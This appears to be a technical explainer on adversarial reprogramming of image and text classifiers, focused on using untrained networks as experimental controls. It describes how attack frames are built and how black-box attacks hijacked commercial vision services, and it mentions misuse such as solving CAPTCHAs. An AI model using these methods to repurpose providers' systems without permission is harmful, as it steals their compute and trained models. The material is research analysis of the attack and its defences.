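# Untrained networks as controls for adversarial reprogramming

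## What is adversarial reprogramming, and why try it on an untrained network?

Adversarial reprogramming makes a neural network do a task it wasn't trained for by changing only its inputs. The attacker leaves the network's parameters unchanged, learns one pattern to attach to every input, and chooses how to translate the network's answers, so that "goldfish", for example, means the digit 1. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the technique in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They used it to make six networks trained to name objects in photographs classify handwritten digits instead, with more than 90% accuracy on unseen digits. They also tried the attack on untrained copies of those networks, as a control to help show how much of its success depends on what a network learned in training.

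A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In a neural network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The layout of the layers is the network's architecture, and the weights determine what that layout computes. Training sets the weights. An optimiser runs labelled examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

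Before the first of those steps, the weights need starting values, which engineers usually draw at random. This is called random initialisation. The spread of the random values has to suit the size of the layers, or the signal shrinks or grows too much as it passes through the network. An untrained network is one left in this starting state. It still turns any image into a list of scores, but the scores are unrelated to the image's label.

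### What changes and what stays fixed

Call the network under attack the victim, and write it as f. In the 2018 experiments f took a photograph and returned scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The new task has its own inputs, x, and its own set of answers. The attacker supplies two functions to bridge the difference. The input map h_f turns x into something the victim accepts, and the label map h_g translates the victim's output into an answer to the new task. The aim is to choose them so that

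h_g(f(h_f(x))) = the correct answer for x

for as many inputs as possible. The weights of f stay fixed throughout. The learned part of h_f is the adversarial program.

Elsayed and colleagues used two simple maps. Their h_f placed the small input in the middle of a large image and filled the border with the program, and their h_g was a lookup table. The formula also allows more complex maps, though, and an input map with enough learned parameters could do much of the new task before the victim receives the input.

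### A digit in a frame

In one example, the attacker wants to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. The victim is Inception V3, an ImageNet network that takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. The attacker starts with an arbitrary label map, which assigns the first ten ImageNet classes to the ten digits in order: "tench" is 0, "goldfish" is 1, "white shark" is 2, and so on up to "ostrich" for 9.

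Next the attacker places the digit in the centre of a 299 by 299 image that is otherwise zero. Call this padded image X. The digit covers less than one per cent of it. The rest is room for the program, which has the form

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. M is a mask of the same size, 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, the same range as the victim's rescaled pixel values. Since tanh(0) is 0, the program is 0 in the centre and doesn't change the digit. The border has 265,851 numbers to learn. The victim receives X + P, a small digit inside a large frame of coloured noise.

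At first the frame is useless and the victim's scores have nothing to do with digits. To improve it, the attacker minimises

−log Pr(h_g(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

averaged over the training digits, and does so over W alone. Here y is the true digit, and h_g runs backwards, from the digit to the ImageNet class that stands for it. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. If the image holds a 1 and the victim gives "goldfish" a probability of one per cent, the loss is about 4.6; at ninety per cent it is about 0.1. The second term, with a small constant λ, discourages extreme values in W and so reduces overfitting. The optimiser traces the loss back through all the victim's layers to the border pixels and adjusts those. The victim's weights enter into the calculation, but they never move. Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 of these steps for each of their six ImageNet networks.

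After that, the attacker needs to store only one picture. For each new digit, they paste the digit into the frame and submit the result to the victim network, which does nearly all the computing. They then look up which digit the returned class stands for.

The frame is the same for every digit, so it carries no information about which digit is in the middle. It adds a constant offset to the first layer. Any separation between a 3 and an 8 must come from how later layers respond to the digit and frame together, so the attack needs a nonlinear victim network.

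### How it differs from its neighbours

Adversarial reprogramming is easily confused with adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses that term for a test input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In reprogramming, there is no correct prediction to spoil. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, and the same pattern has to work for every input. Some adversarial examples also use one pattern for many inputs. Elsayed and colleagues mention a printed patch that makes many classifiers report a toaster when it is in view. But the patch's designer picks "toaster" in advance, whereas a reprogrammer does not know the answer for the next digit and relies on the victim model to compute it. Reprogramming is perhaps closer to older techniques in computer security, such as "parasitic computing", in which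 someone exploits a communication protocol to make other people's machines solve a problem for them.

Transfer learning and reprogramming both reuse a network for another task, but transfer learning allows changes to the model. In fine-tuning, its usual form, engineers continue training the network on the new data, which changes its weights. A lighter version leaves the network as it is and trains a new linear classifier on its internal features. Reprogramming works only at the network's input and output.

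The boundary between reprogramming and transfer learning is less firm when the label map is itself trained. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes label maps ranging from a random one-to-one pairing of classes to a fully connected layer that gradient descent fits to all the victim's scores. Fitting that layer means training a small classifier on top of the victim, which is hard to distinguish from the lighter version of transfer learning, except that it works on the final scores.

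In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, they have little or none, though they may be able to send queries and read the replies. The recipe for the digits is white-box, since it needs gradients through the victim's layers. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, estimated the gradient instead. They shifted W slightly in a random direction, observed how much the loss changed, and averaged over several directions. With q directions, this takes q + 1 queries for every image at every step. They reprogrammed two commercial image services, from Clarifai and Microsoft, to classify autism from maps of brain connectivity, for less than $24 in total. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, showed that a provider who keeps a record of recent queries can spot the long runs of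 near-duplicates this method produces and block the account.

The untrained control requires white-box access. Outsiders can't replace a commercial service's weights with random ones, so researchers can run the comparison only on architectures they can build themselves.

### The technique today

Most current work has dropped the word "adversarial", and much of it has no adversary. The usual name is model reprogramming, or visual reprogramming for work on images. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes the method as wrapping a frozen model in a learnable input transformation and a learnable output mapping, with successes on images, text, time series and protein sequences. For images, *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) still gives the 2018 formula, tanh(W ⊙ M), as a standard program, alongside a "watermarking" variant that lays the learned pattern over the whole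 image.

*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats model reprogramming, prompt tuning and ordinary prompting as one family. In prompt tuning, engineers train a few vectors and place them in front of the embedded text (the vectors that represent the words inside a language model) while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained vectors play the same role as the frame around the digit. Ordinary prompting uses written instructions or examples, without any training.

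### Where does the accuracy come from?

When a reprogrammed network scores well, researchers usually credit what the network, called the victim, had already learned. Ye and colleagues write that an ImageNet network has learned features for edges, textures, parts and objects, and that a good input pattern maps the new data onto them. Tsai and colleagues likewise attribute their medical results to the feature extraction of ImageNet classifiers. This explanation may well be right, but a high score with a trained victim does not establish it.

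The program is itself trained on the new task. In the digit example, the optimiser fits more than a quarter of a million numbers to labelled digits, so some of the accuracy could owe little to the photographs the victim was trained on.

A random network already transforms its input in a rich, nonlinear way, and the attacker can search for a frame that makes the transformation useful. Elsayed and colleagues cited theory in which very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of functions, so that a task may not require training the middle layers. Others had used networks with random weights to generate images. It was therefore somewhat surprising that most of the untrained networks they attacked did much worse than the trained ones. They concluded that the task a network was originally trained on matters. They also acknowledged that the random weights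 might have been badly scaled, and they could not tell whether good programs did not exist for these networks or the optimiser had failed to find them.

Four years later, in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) called this a central question about the technique: "Can neural networks with random weights be adversarially reprogrammed", and how does training affect the answer? They answered yes to the first part, under suitable conditions.

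A similar question is how much of the accuracy comes from the way the victim's outputs are read. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the input program at its starting values, ran each training image through a frozen ImageNet network once, and fitted a linear rule to all 1,000 output scores. This reached 68.6 per cent accuracy on average over twelve image tasks, compared with 56.3 per cent for a method that trained a program and a linear output layer together for 200 epochs (passes through the data). So in much reprogramming work, the learned input may have contributed less than its long training suggested, and a better reading of the victim's output could have done more. The trained program did do better on photographs of house numbers, with 82.1 per cent against 72.3. All these runs used a trained victim, so they don't show how much the victim's training contributed.

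### What turns on the answer

Elsayed and colleagues saw adversarial reprogramming as a means of theft. In their example, an attacker reprograms the image classifier behind a cloud photo service to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots out, and then opens spam accounts in bulk. They also saw a major danger that someone might use a provider's machines for work the provider's ethical rules forbid. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues rate "neural net reprogramming" as important to critical. However, they class it as abuse of a service, which a provider would normally handle by disabling the offender's account.

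An attacker could steal computing time or the learning stored in the network's weights, and the untrained control helps test for the second. If a victim with random weights does the new job as well as the trained one, the attacker has gained nothing from the training. They could generate random weights on their own computer and attack those without paying for queries or risking an account, so the service gives them only the use of its processors. If the trained victim does far better, the attacker benefits from an expensive training run without paying for it.

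For legitimate users, the question mostly affects cost and the choice of model. Tsai and colleagues wanted to use reprogramming in medicine, where labelled images are scarce and a hospital may be unable to train a large network. If reprogramming works because the victim was trained, it makes sense to look for a well-trained victim and pay for access to it. If the training doesn't matter, a random network would work as well and cost nothing to train, and the hospital should also ask whether a small classifier trained directly on its images would be enough. Englert and Lazić argue more generally that knowing when training is unnecessary, or even a hindrance, would save money and energy.

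## What does the untrained control isolate, and how is it built?

To interpret an untrained victim's score, researchers need three others: the score from guessing, the score of the adversarial program alone, and the score of the trained victim. For example, if a random network classifies 93 per cent of a test set correctly and guessing gets 20 per cent, the result is well above chance, but the network has added nothing if the program also gets 93 per cent without it.

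### Four rungs of comparison

The lowest baseline is random guessing, which is right 1/c of the time when there are c equally common classes. If the classes are uneven, always choosing the most common one does better, so that class's share of the examples is the fairer baseline.

In the program-only control, the researcher keeps the adversarial program, removes the victim network and trains a simple output layer in its place. Any accuracy above chance comes from what the program and that layer learned from the labelled examples.

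The size of the rise depends on the kind of program. The frame around a handwritten digit contributes nothing by itself, so the control reduces to a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) report in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* that such a classifier reaches about 92 per cent accuracy on MNIST. That accuracy comes entirely from the trained output layer. The 2018 attack had a fixed lookup table instead.

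A program for text can do more, because it transforms every word. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021), the program turns each word into a coloured patch, and an image classifier receives the patches as one picture. To test the program alone, the researchers averaged the learned patches for each text and gave the average to a linear layer. This method classified 87.75 per cent of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, but only 50.41 per cent of sequences in a three-class DNA task, where the order of the letters matters.

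The untrained control measures how well adversarial reprogramming works when the victim network has the architecture but no learned weights. The trained victim has the same architecture and faces the same attack, so the difference between the two victims' scores is the effect of training.

The untrained score alone doesn't show how much of the result comes from the program and how much from the architecture. A score of 93 per cent could mean that the program does everything and the random network just passes the result along, or that the program does very little and the random network supplies useful features. Distinguishing these cases requires the program-only control, which many reprogramming experiments leave out.

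Two simple formulas summarise the comparison. Let T be the accuracy with the trained victim, U the accuracy with the untrained victim, and F the floor, meaning the accuracy reachable without any useful computation by the victim. Then

training gap = T − U

share reached without training = (U − F) / (T − F).

The share is 0 when the untrained victim does no better than the floor and 1 when it matches the trained victim. It is useful only when T is well above F, since otherwise the formula divides by a number close to zero.

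### Surnames in a question classifier

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) gives enough figures for a worked example. The victim networks were trained to sort questions into six classes by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The new task was to sort surnames into five languages of origin: Dutch, Scottish, Polish, Korean and Portuguese, with 3,632 names for training and 909 for testing.

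A question classifier accepts words, so the program replaces each letter of the surname with a word from the classifier's vocabulary. To choose the word for position i, it takes the letters in a window around i, looks up a list of word scores for each letter, and adds the lists:

h_i = Σ θ[j, t_(i+⌊k/2⌋−j)], summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

π_i = softmax(h_i).

Here t_i is the letter at position i, k is the context width (five letters in these experiments), and θ is the learned table of scores. Softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities, and the program draws a word from them. One trained program turned "Murphy" into a string that included "world", "city" and "university". The victim classified the string as a question about a location, which the label map translates as "Scottish".

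With 66 characters and 1,205 words, θ holds 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 numbers, more than a hundred for every name in the training set. The program therefore plausibly does some of the classifying.

The closest Neekhara and colleagues came to an exact program-only control here was a one-layer convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters along the surname. They gave it the same five-letter window as the program, trained it directly on the surnames and averaged its activations over each name. The table uses this network's score as the floor, with guessing as an alternative. The table covers two victim networks, a larger CNN and an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running state.

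| | CNN victim | LSTM victim |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among five languages | 20 | 20 |
| One-layer CNN, in place of the program alone | 71.51 | 71.51 |
| Untrained victim (U) | 93.06 | 44.33 |
| Trained victim (T) | 99.22 | 97.03 |
| Training gap (T − U) | 6.16 | 52.70 |
| Share, with F = 71.51 | 0.78 | −1.07 |
| Share, with F = 20 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

For the CNN, the training gap is 6.16 points, or 56 of the 909 test names. With a program fitted to it, the random network covered about 0.78 of the distance from the floor to the trained victim. This share is (93.06 − 71.51) / (99.22 − 71.51), or 21.55 / 27.71. If the floor is 20, the share rises to 0.92, but it then includes accuracy that a small classifier could reach without the untrained victim.

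Even 0.78 may overstate the random network's share, because the one-layer CNN is only a rough substitute for the program. The real program picks one of 1,205 words at each position, so it can use a particular word to mark an informative group of letters. A linear layer that counted those words might well score more than 71.51. If it scored a hypothetical 90, the share would fall to 0.33, but the training gap would still be 6.16 because it doesn't depend on the floor. The gap is therefore the safer figure to report when the program-only control is missing.

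The untrained LSTM scores far below the floor. The program and the random LSTM together get 44.33 per cent of the names right, whereas a classifier that averages activations over five-letter windows gets 71.51. The untrained LSTM appears to have destroyed information the program could have used. This is plausible because Neekhara and colleagues took the LSTM's prediction from the last step, so anything the program writes early in the sequence has to survive a series of random updates. Lu and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits when they trained the input and output layers around a frozen random LSTM. Accuracy was 70.9 per cent with three LSTM layers and 11.7 per cent, close to guessing, with twelve. Both are below the 92 per cent that a linear classifier gets on the pixels.

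The LSTM may simply have given the same answer for every name. If one of the five languages accounted for about 44 per cent of the test names, always answering with that language would get the same score. Neekhara and colleagues do not report how the test names divide among the languages.

### Why the parts need not add up

In the CNN column, the differences between neighbouring scores are 20, 51.51, 21.55 and 6.16 points. They would add up to T, here 99.22, whatever the networks were doing, so the total isn't evidence that luck, the program, the architecture and training respectively contributed those amounts.

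One problem is that the optimiser fits a new program for each victim, adapting it to what that victim can do. A trained network may do most of the classifying, whereas with a random network the program may do most of it. The 21.55 points are therefore not a fixed contribution that the architecture also makes in the trained victim.

The program and the trained victim may also have overlapping abilities. If both can detect a typical Polish ending, the credit goes to whichever is added to the comparison first, which here is always the program. Conversely, if each is useless alone but they work well together, the credit goes to whichever is added last.

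Accuracy also has a ceiling, so gains near it look small. Training cut the CNN's error rate on surnames from 6.94 per cent to 0.78 per cent, removing almost nine tenths of the remaining errors. The same experiment can therefore be described as a share of 0.78 "without training" or a ninefold reduction in errors "from training".

The trained output layer in the program-only control causes a further mismatch, because the surname attack used a fixed label map, with one question class per language. A random victim may preserve all the information in the program's words but spread it over its six outputs in a way that a fixed map can't decode. A negative share can therefore mean that information was lost, or just that the control's output layer extracted it better. Researchers could find out which by giving the untrained victim a trained output layer as well.

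### Capacity and trainability

T and U are both scores of the program that the optimiser found. A high score proves that a good program exists, but a low score may only mean that the optimiser missed one. The untrained score is therefore only a lower bound on the victim's capacity, meaning what some program could make it compute. The victim's trainability is how easily gradient-based optimisation finds such a program.

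Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether their random networks had no good program to find or whether optimisation failed to find one. The same uncertainty applied to their trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where reprogramming worked only moderately well. They reported that optimisation on the random networks was very difficult, which suggests poor trainability, but the result would look much the same if no good program existed.

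Trainability might differ partly because of the scale of the weights. If every layer halves the size of the signal, fifty layers reduce it to less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. The gradient shrinks in much the same way as it travels back to the input, so the program hardly changes. Trained weights are less likely to have this problem, since training would have failed if the gradient had vanished.

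Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that treats the victim as approximately linear around each input. It finds that success depends on the size of the average input gradient, because one program has to work for all inputs. This average is larger when the gradients of different inputs point the same way and when the input has more dimensions. The analysis is less convincing as a way to predict success. Englert and Lazić note that in the accompanying experiments, gradient alignment before reprogramming did not correlate significantly with the accuracy reached. Alignment after reprogramming did, but by then the attacker already knows the accuracy.

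Capacity can be studied without an optimiser. Englert and Lazić prove that good programs exist for certain random two-layer networks by solving a set of linear equations for the program. No such construction exists for the deep networks in most experiments, so researchers can only search harder, using more steps, several starting points and other learning rates. If U keeps rising, the earlier gap was partly a difference in trainability. Researchers can also check the program's accuracy on its training data. If it is low, the program hasn't fitted even those examples, so overfitting can't be the main problem.

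### Random weights and half-random weights

A full description of an untrained victim includes the distribution of its random weights, because the distribution matters. Most researchers use the default for the architecture. Englert and Lazić took theirs from Keras, a software library that mostly draws weights uniformly from a range scaled to each layer's size and sets the biases to zero. One of their six architectures, EfficientNet-B0, instead uses a bell curve with the tails cut off for many of its layers. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) specifies Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, reduced to 0.02/√(2n) in the feed-forward layers of a network with n layers. These defaults are designed to be a good starting point for training the whole network, not to make a frozen network easy to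 reprogram.

Training changes both the scale and the arrangement of a network's weights, and an ordinary untrained victim lacks both changes. An intermediate control can separate the two. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) built one in *Transfusion*, a study of transfer learning in medical imaging. For each layer of an ImageNet network, they measured the mean and variance of the trained weights, then drew random weights with the same mean and variance. This keeps the scale but destroys the learned features.

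They then trained the whole network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the rescaled weights sped up learning considerably. With 10,000 training images, a ResNet-50 that started from ordinary random weights scored 93.3 per cent on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Rescaled random weights gave 94.4 and pretrained weights 94.8. Scale alone therefore accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points, although with 100,000 images all three scores were within 0.2 points. These proportions may not carry over to reprogramming, where the victim network can't adjust its weights afterwards. But the experiment shows that a benefit researchers would naturally credit to "learned features" can come mostly from the scale of the weights. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of control for frozen transformers.

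Randomly shuffling the trained weights within each layer is a stricter control, because it preserves every value, including rare large ones that a bell curve would miss. If a shuffled victim does as well as the trained one, the learned arrangement wasn't needed. If it does no better than an ordinary random victim, the scale of the weights doesn't explain the random victim's poor result. A researcher can also do the reverse, keeping the trained arrangement but rescaling each layer's weights to their size before training.

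Many image networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from the signal and rescale it by a stored variance. In a trained victim, these values come from the training images. In a new network they are usually 0 and 1, so the layers have no effect and the untrained victim effectively lacks part of its architecture. Englert and Lazić set these values by passing one batch of 50 random noise images through each random network and storing the mean and variance of the signal reaching each layer, then froze everything. The noise contained nothing about digits, so this step could not give the victim any information about the new task. The image results depend heavily on whether these values are set.

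### Giving both victims the same chance

The gap measures the effect of training only if the attacker tries equally hard on both networks, and the first experiment with the control did not quite meet this condition. The supplementary tables of Elsayed and colleagues list different settings for trained and random networks on the digit task. For the trained ResNet V2 152, the optimiser used 400 images per step for 60,000 steps, or 24 million image presentations. For the random version, it used 80 images per step for the same number of steps, or 4.8 million presentations. The difference was smaller for Inception V3, with 24 million presentations for the trained network and 20 million, over more steps, for the random one. The penalty on large program values was also a fifth as strong for the random networks. It isn't clear that any of these differences changed the outcome, but the untrained ResNet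 had a fifth as many image presentations on a harder optimisation problem.

Using the same settings for both victims makes the comparison cleaner. The supplement to *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* reports using the same white-box settings for pretrained and untrained victims. The programs ran for 500 epochs, and the researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy. But identical settings can be unfair if they were chosen to suit the trained victim. A learning rate that works for the trained victim may be too small for an untrained one with weaker gradients. Equal effort means trying the same range of settings on each victim and choosing the best for each on validation data.

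The control also requires reprogramming the trained and untrained networks in the same study. Englert and Lazić reprogrammed only random networks and compared their results with the accuracies that Elsayed and colleagues had published for trained ones. The two teams used different optimiser settings and partly different ways of combining the digit with the program, so the difference between their accuracies is a rough comparison, not strictly a training gap.

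The label map raises a similar issue, since it can be fixed or recomputed for each victim. Englert and Lazić, like Elsayed and colleagues, used the same map for every victim. In their cross-modal attack, Neekhara and colleagues gave each victim a blank image, ranked its classes by score, and assigned the highest-scoring ones to the new labels in turn until each label had ten. A fixed map keeps the attack identical across victims, while a recomputed one comes closer to the best possible attack on each network. In a random network, no class has a meaning and all the outputs come from the same distribution, so a fixed map is as good as a random one on average. In a trained network, some classes may suit the new task much better than others, so recomputing the map could help the trained victim more and widen the gap between it and the random one. If the map has learned weights, it belongs in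 the program-only control as well.

A single random network may be unusually good or bad, so researchers should repeat the attack on several random initializations. Englert and Lazić averaged results over five for every setting, whereas Elsayed and colleagues give one figure for each architecture. Repeating the training of the trained network takes more compute. In their transfer learning experiments, Raghu and colleagues repeated only the last stage from one fixed set of trained weights, rather than training the network from scratch each time, because people use transfer learning that way in practice. If a reprogramming study does the same, the spread in T reflects repeated attacks on one trained network and leaves out variation from its original training.

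The program should also be the same size for both networks being compared. This is automatic when they share an architecture, but not when their architectures differ. A program that covers the whole input has 150,528 adjustable numbers for a network that takes 224 by 224 pixel colour images, and 268,203 for Inception V3, which takes larger images. If an untrained Inception V3 does better than a network with smaller inputs, its larger program may be part of the reason.

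### Choices that apply only to images or only to text

With images, the attacker has to decide how large the new picture should be, where to put it and how strong to make the program around it. Englert and Lazić compared two schemes. In one, they scaled the digit to a fraction r of the program's width and pasted it over the centre. With r ≈ 0.214, the digit takes up 48 of 224 pixels in each direction. In the other, they stretched the digit to the full size of the program and blended the two as

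v · I + (1 − v) · P,

where I is the stretched digit, P the program and v the weight of the digit. At v ≈ 0.046 the digit is only faintly visible. If r or v is 0, the victim receives no digit, and if it is 1, there is no program. Somewhere in between is a balance that suits the victim, and there is no reason to expect the same balance for trained and random weights. A value tuned on one and reused on the other would bias the gap in the same way as a badly chosen learning rate.

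In text attacks, the victim's vocabulary helps determine the size of the program. In another experiment by Neekhara and colleagues, the new task was to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative, using a vocabulary of 955 words. The program had 429,750 numbers when the victim was a surname classifier with 90 characters, and 47.75 million when it was a film review classifier with 10,000 words. Two untrained victims with the same layers can therefore need programs that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, just because their trained counterparts came from different tasks. Only the trained and untrained versions of the same victim are directly comparable.

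The context width k sets how much of the task the program can do itself. At k = 1 it is a simple substitution that always treats a given letter the same way, and accuracy was markedly lower than with wider windows. As k grows, the program can respond to longer groups of letters and depends less on the victim. Neekhara and colleagues considered using a full translation network as the program but rejected the idea because it would take as much computation as training a new classifier. It would also make the untrained control nearly useless, since such a program could solve the task before the victim receives the input and pass the answer through almost any victim.

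Text programs have one more setting, the sampling temperature. Words are discrete, so the optimiser can't adjust them slightly as it does with pixels. Instead, during training the program gives the victim a weighted blend of words, and the temperature controls how evenly they are mixed. If the program assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words, a temperature of 2 gives a blend of about 0.55 and 0.45, and a temperature of 0.2 gives about 0.88 and 0.12, ignoring the random noise that the method adds. For the CNN in the surname example, the temperature fell from 2 to 0.2 over the first 15 epochs. For the LSTM it fell only to 0.5, over 5 epochs, so the LSTM's program trained on more mixed input. An untrained victim might respond to blends quite differently from single words, and a temperature schedule that works for the trained victim could give the untrained one a program that fails once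 it has to choose single words.

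## Do untrained image classifiers resist reprogramming?

In the first experiment to use untrained networks as a control, reprogramming largely failed on five of six image networks, but it worked almost as well on the sixth as on the trained version. Elsayed and colleagues took the six ImageNet architectures they had already reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits, replaced the trained weights with random ones, and repeated the attack with the same kind of frame and the same label map. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each network classified correctly.

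| Architecture | Trained victim | Untrained victim | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 18.6 | 77.9 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 11.4 | 86.1 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 85.0 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 79.1 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 1.7 |

Inception networks apply filters of several sizes in parallel. ResNets consist of residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The last number in a ResNet's name is roughly its number of layers.

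The two lowest scores are exactly what a network would get by giving the same answer every time. MNIST's 10,000 test images include 1,135 ones and 1,032 twos, and the unrounded scores of Inception-ResNet V2 and ResNet V2 152 were 11.35 and 10.32 per cent. So the optimiser had almost certainly found a frame that sent every image to the same one of the ten permitted classes, whatever the digit. If a network's output doesn't depend on the digit, a frame can only raise or lower a class's score for all images at once. At best, it can match the predicted probabilities to the frequencies of the ten digits, which leaves the loss at about ln 10, or 2.30. The scores near 18 per cent would fit a network that recognises one digit fairly well and gives a single answer for the rest.

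Elsayed and colleagues tested the untrained networks only on MNIST. They also reprogrammed the trained networks to count squares, with 97.6 to almost 100 per cent accuracy, and to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with 59 to 69 per cent accuracy, but reported no untrained scores for comparison.

### Did the random networks get a weaker attack?

The optimiser settings differed between the trained and random networks, as the previous section described for two of the networks. With the full list, readers can check whether the differences coincide with the failures. Every trained network had 24 million image presentations. Among the random networks, Inception V3 and V4 had 20 million, Inception-ResNet V2 and ResNet V2 50 had 12 million, and the two deeper ResNets had 4.8 million.

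More presentations did not consistently produce higher scores. ResNet V2 50 succeeded with 12 million, while Inception-ResNet V2 failed completely with the same number. Inception V4 had 20 million and reached only 18.6 per cent. A shorter attack is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failures among the Inception networks.

Insufficient training is harder to rule out for the two deepest ResNets, partly because of the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. For all twelve victims in the table, it started at 0.05 and fell by 4 per cent after every two passes through the training data. The programs for the trained victims had 400 passes, by which point the rate was about 0.000014. Those for the random ResNet V2 101 and 152 had only 80, and the rate was still near 0.01 when they ended, so they missed the long final phase of small adjustments. That might lower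 accuracy by a few points, but it probably doesn't explain why a network would ignore the digit altogether.

### Do the victims need to have seen anything like a digit?

If training matters, this may be because photographs and digits both contain edges and curves. Elsayed and colleagues tested this explanation on the trained networks by shuffling the pixels of every digit, which left scattered dots with no strokes. The six networks still reached 96.8 to 97.2 per cent accuracy, and four of them did slightly better than on normal digits.

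The shuffled-digit result rules out the simplest account of transfer, in which the victim recognises parts of a digit because its training photographs contained similar shapes. It doesn't rule out a benefit from more general features, since a filter trained to detect fine texture will also respond to a pattern of dots. The result is slightly at odds with the researchers' other conclusion, that the victim's original task matters. If the two tasks don't need to resemble each other, the benefit of training may be quite generic, such as weights of a suitable size. The researchers raised that possibility when they suggested that the random weights were badly scaled. A run with shuffled digits on the untrained ResNet V2 50, the only random network on which reprogramming worked, would have been informative, but they don't report one.

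They also attacked an Inception V3 that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It reached 97.5 per cent accuracy, the same as the ordinary version. This large change in training therefore made no visible difference, whereas leaving the network untrained lowered accuracy by 52 points.

### Other failures with random weights

Two other attempts had similar results. In a July 2018 blog post, *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a programmer stretched each digit to the full size of the input and reprogrammed ResNet-18, a smaller network. The trained network reached 97.87 per cent accuracy and a randomly initialized one reached 44.15 per cent. This was a single run, so it adds only a little evidence.

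The linear analysis of input gradients mentioned in the previous section comes from a more systematic study by Zheng, Feng and colleagues, *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021). They attacked three architectures by putting a frame around MNIST digits and handwritten Chinese digits. They trained each program on 5,000 images and tested it on 1,000. The table compares the results for AlexNet and EfficientNet, the two architectures they attacked with both random weights and weights trained on ImageNet.

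| Victim | MNIST, trained | MNIST, untrained | Chinese digits, trained | Chinese digits, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.1 | 20.5 | 97.2 | 28.7 |
| EfficientNet | 90.6 | 11.8 | 98.1 | 9.0 |

The untrained EfficientNet scored 11.8 and 9.0 per cent both before the attack, when the digits had only a blank border, and after a hundred passes through the training images. Untrained AlexNet started with the same two scores, which suggests that both networks were giving the same answer for every image.

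### Layers that do nothing in a new network

By 2021, it looked as if random image networks mostly couldn't be reprogrammed. Englert and Lazić suspected that the cause was a mundane problem with the batch normalisation layers.

The documentation of Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* gives the formula. For each channel of the signal, a layer that is in use rather than in training computes

output = γ · (input − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

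Here μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, ε is a small constant (0.001 by default) that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are adjustable weights. In a new layer, μ and β are 0, and σ² and γ are 1, so the output is the input divided by √1.001, or 0.9995 times the input.

A batch normalisation layer's initial stored mean and variance don't matter during ordinary training, because the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images instead. It updates the stored values as it goes, so they are ready when training ends. Reprogramming an untrained network skips this training, so the stored values stay at their initial settings. In Keras, marking a batch normalisation layer as not trainable also switches it to the stored values, so a researcher who freezes a new network in the normal way turns its normalisation off without meaning to.

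De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, worked out what this does to a ResNet. Each block adds a correction to its input. With a standard choice of random weights and no normalisation, the correction has the same variance as the input and is uncorrelated with it, so the variance doubles:

Var(after the block) = Var(input) + Var(correction) = 2 · Var(input).

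After l blocks it has grown by a factor of 2ˡ. That factor would be about 65,000 for ResNet V2 50, which has 16 blocks, 9 billion for ResNet V2 101, which has 33, and 10¹⁵ for ResNet V2 152, which has 50. This idealised calculation assumes one layer in each correction, and smaller random weights make the growth slower. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) derives exponential growth for a broader class of residual networks.

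The order matches the 2018 scores of 93.3, 17.6 and 10.3 per cent. When the logits are very large, the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class. Two images that differ only in a small digit will then tend to get the same class with the same near-certainty.

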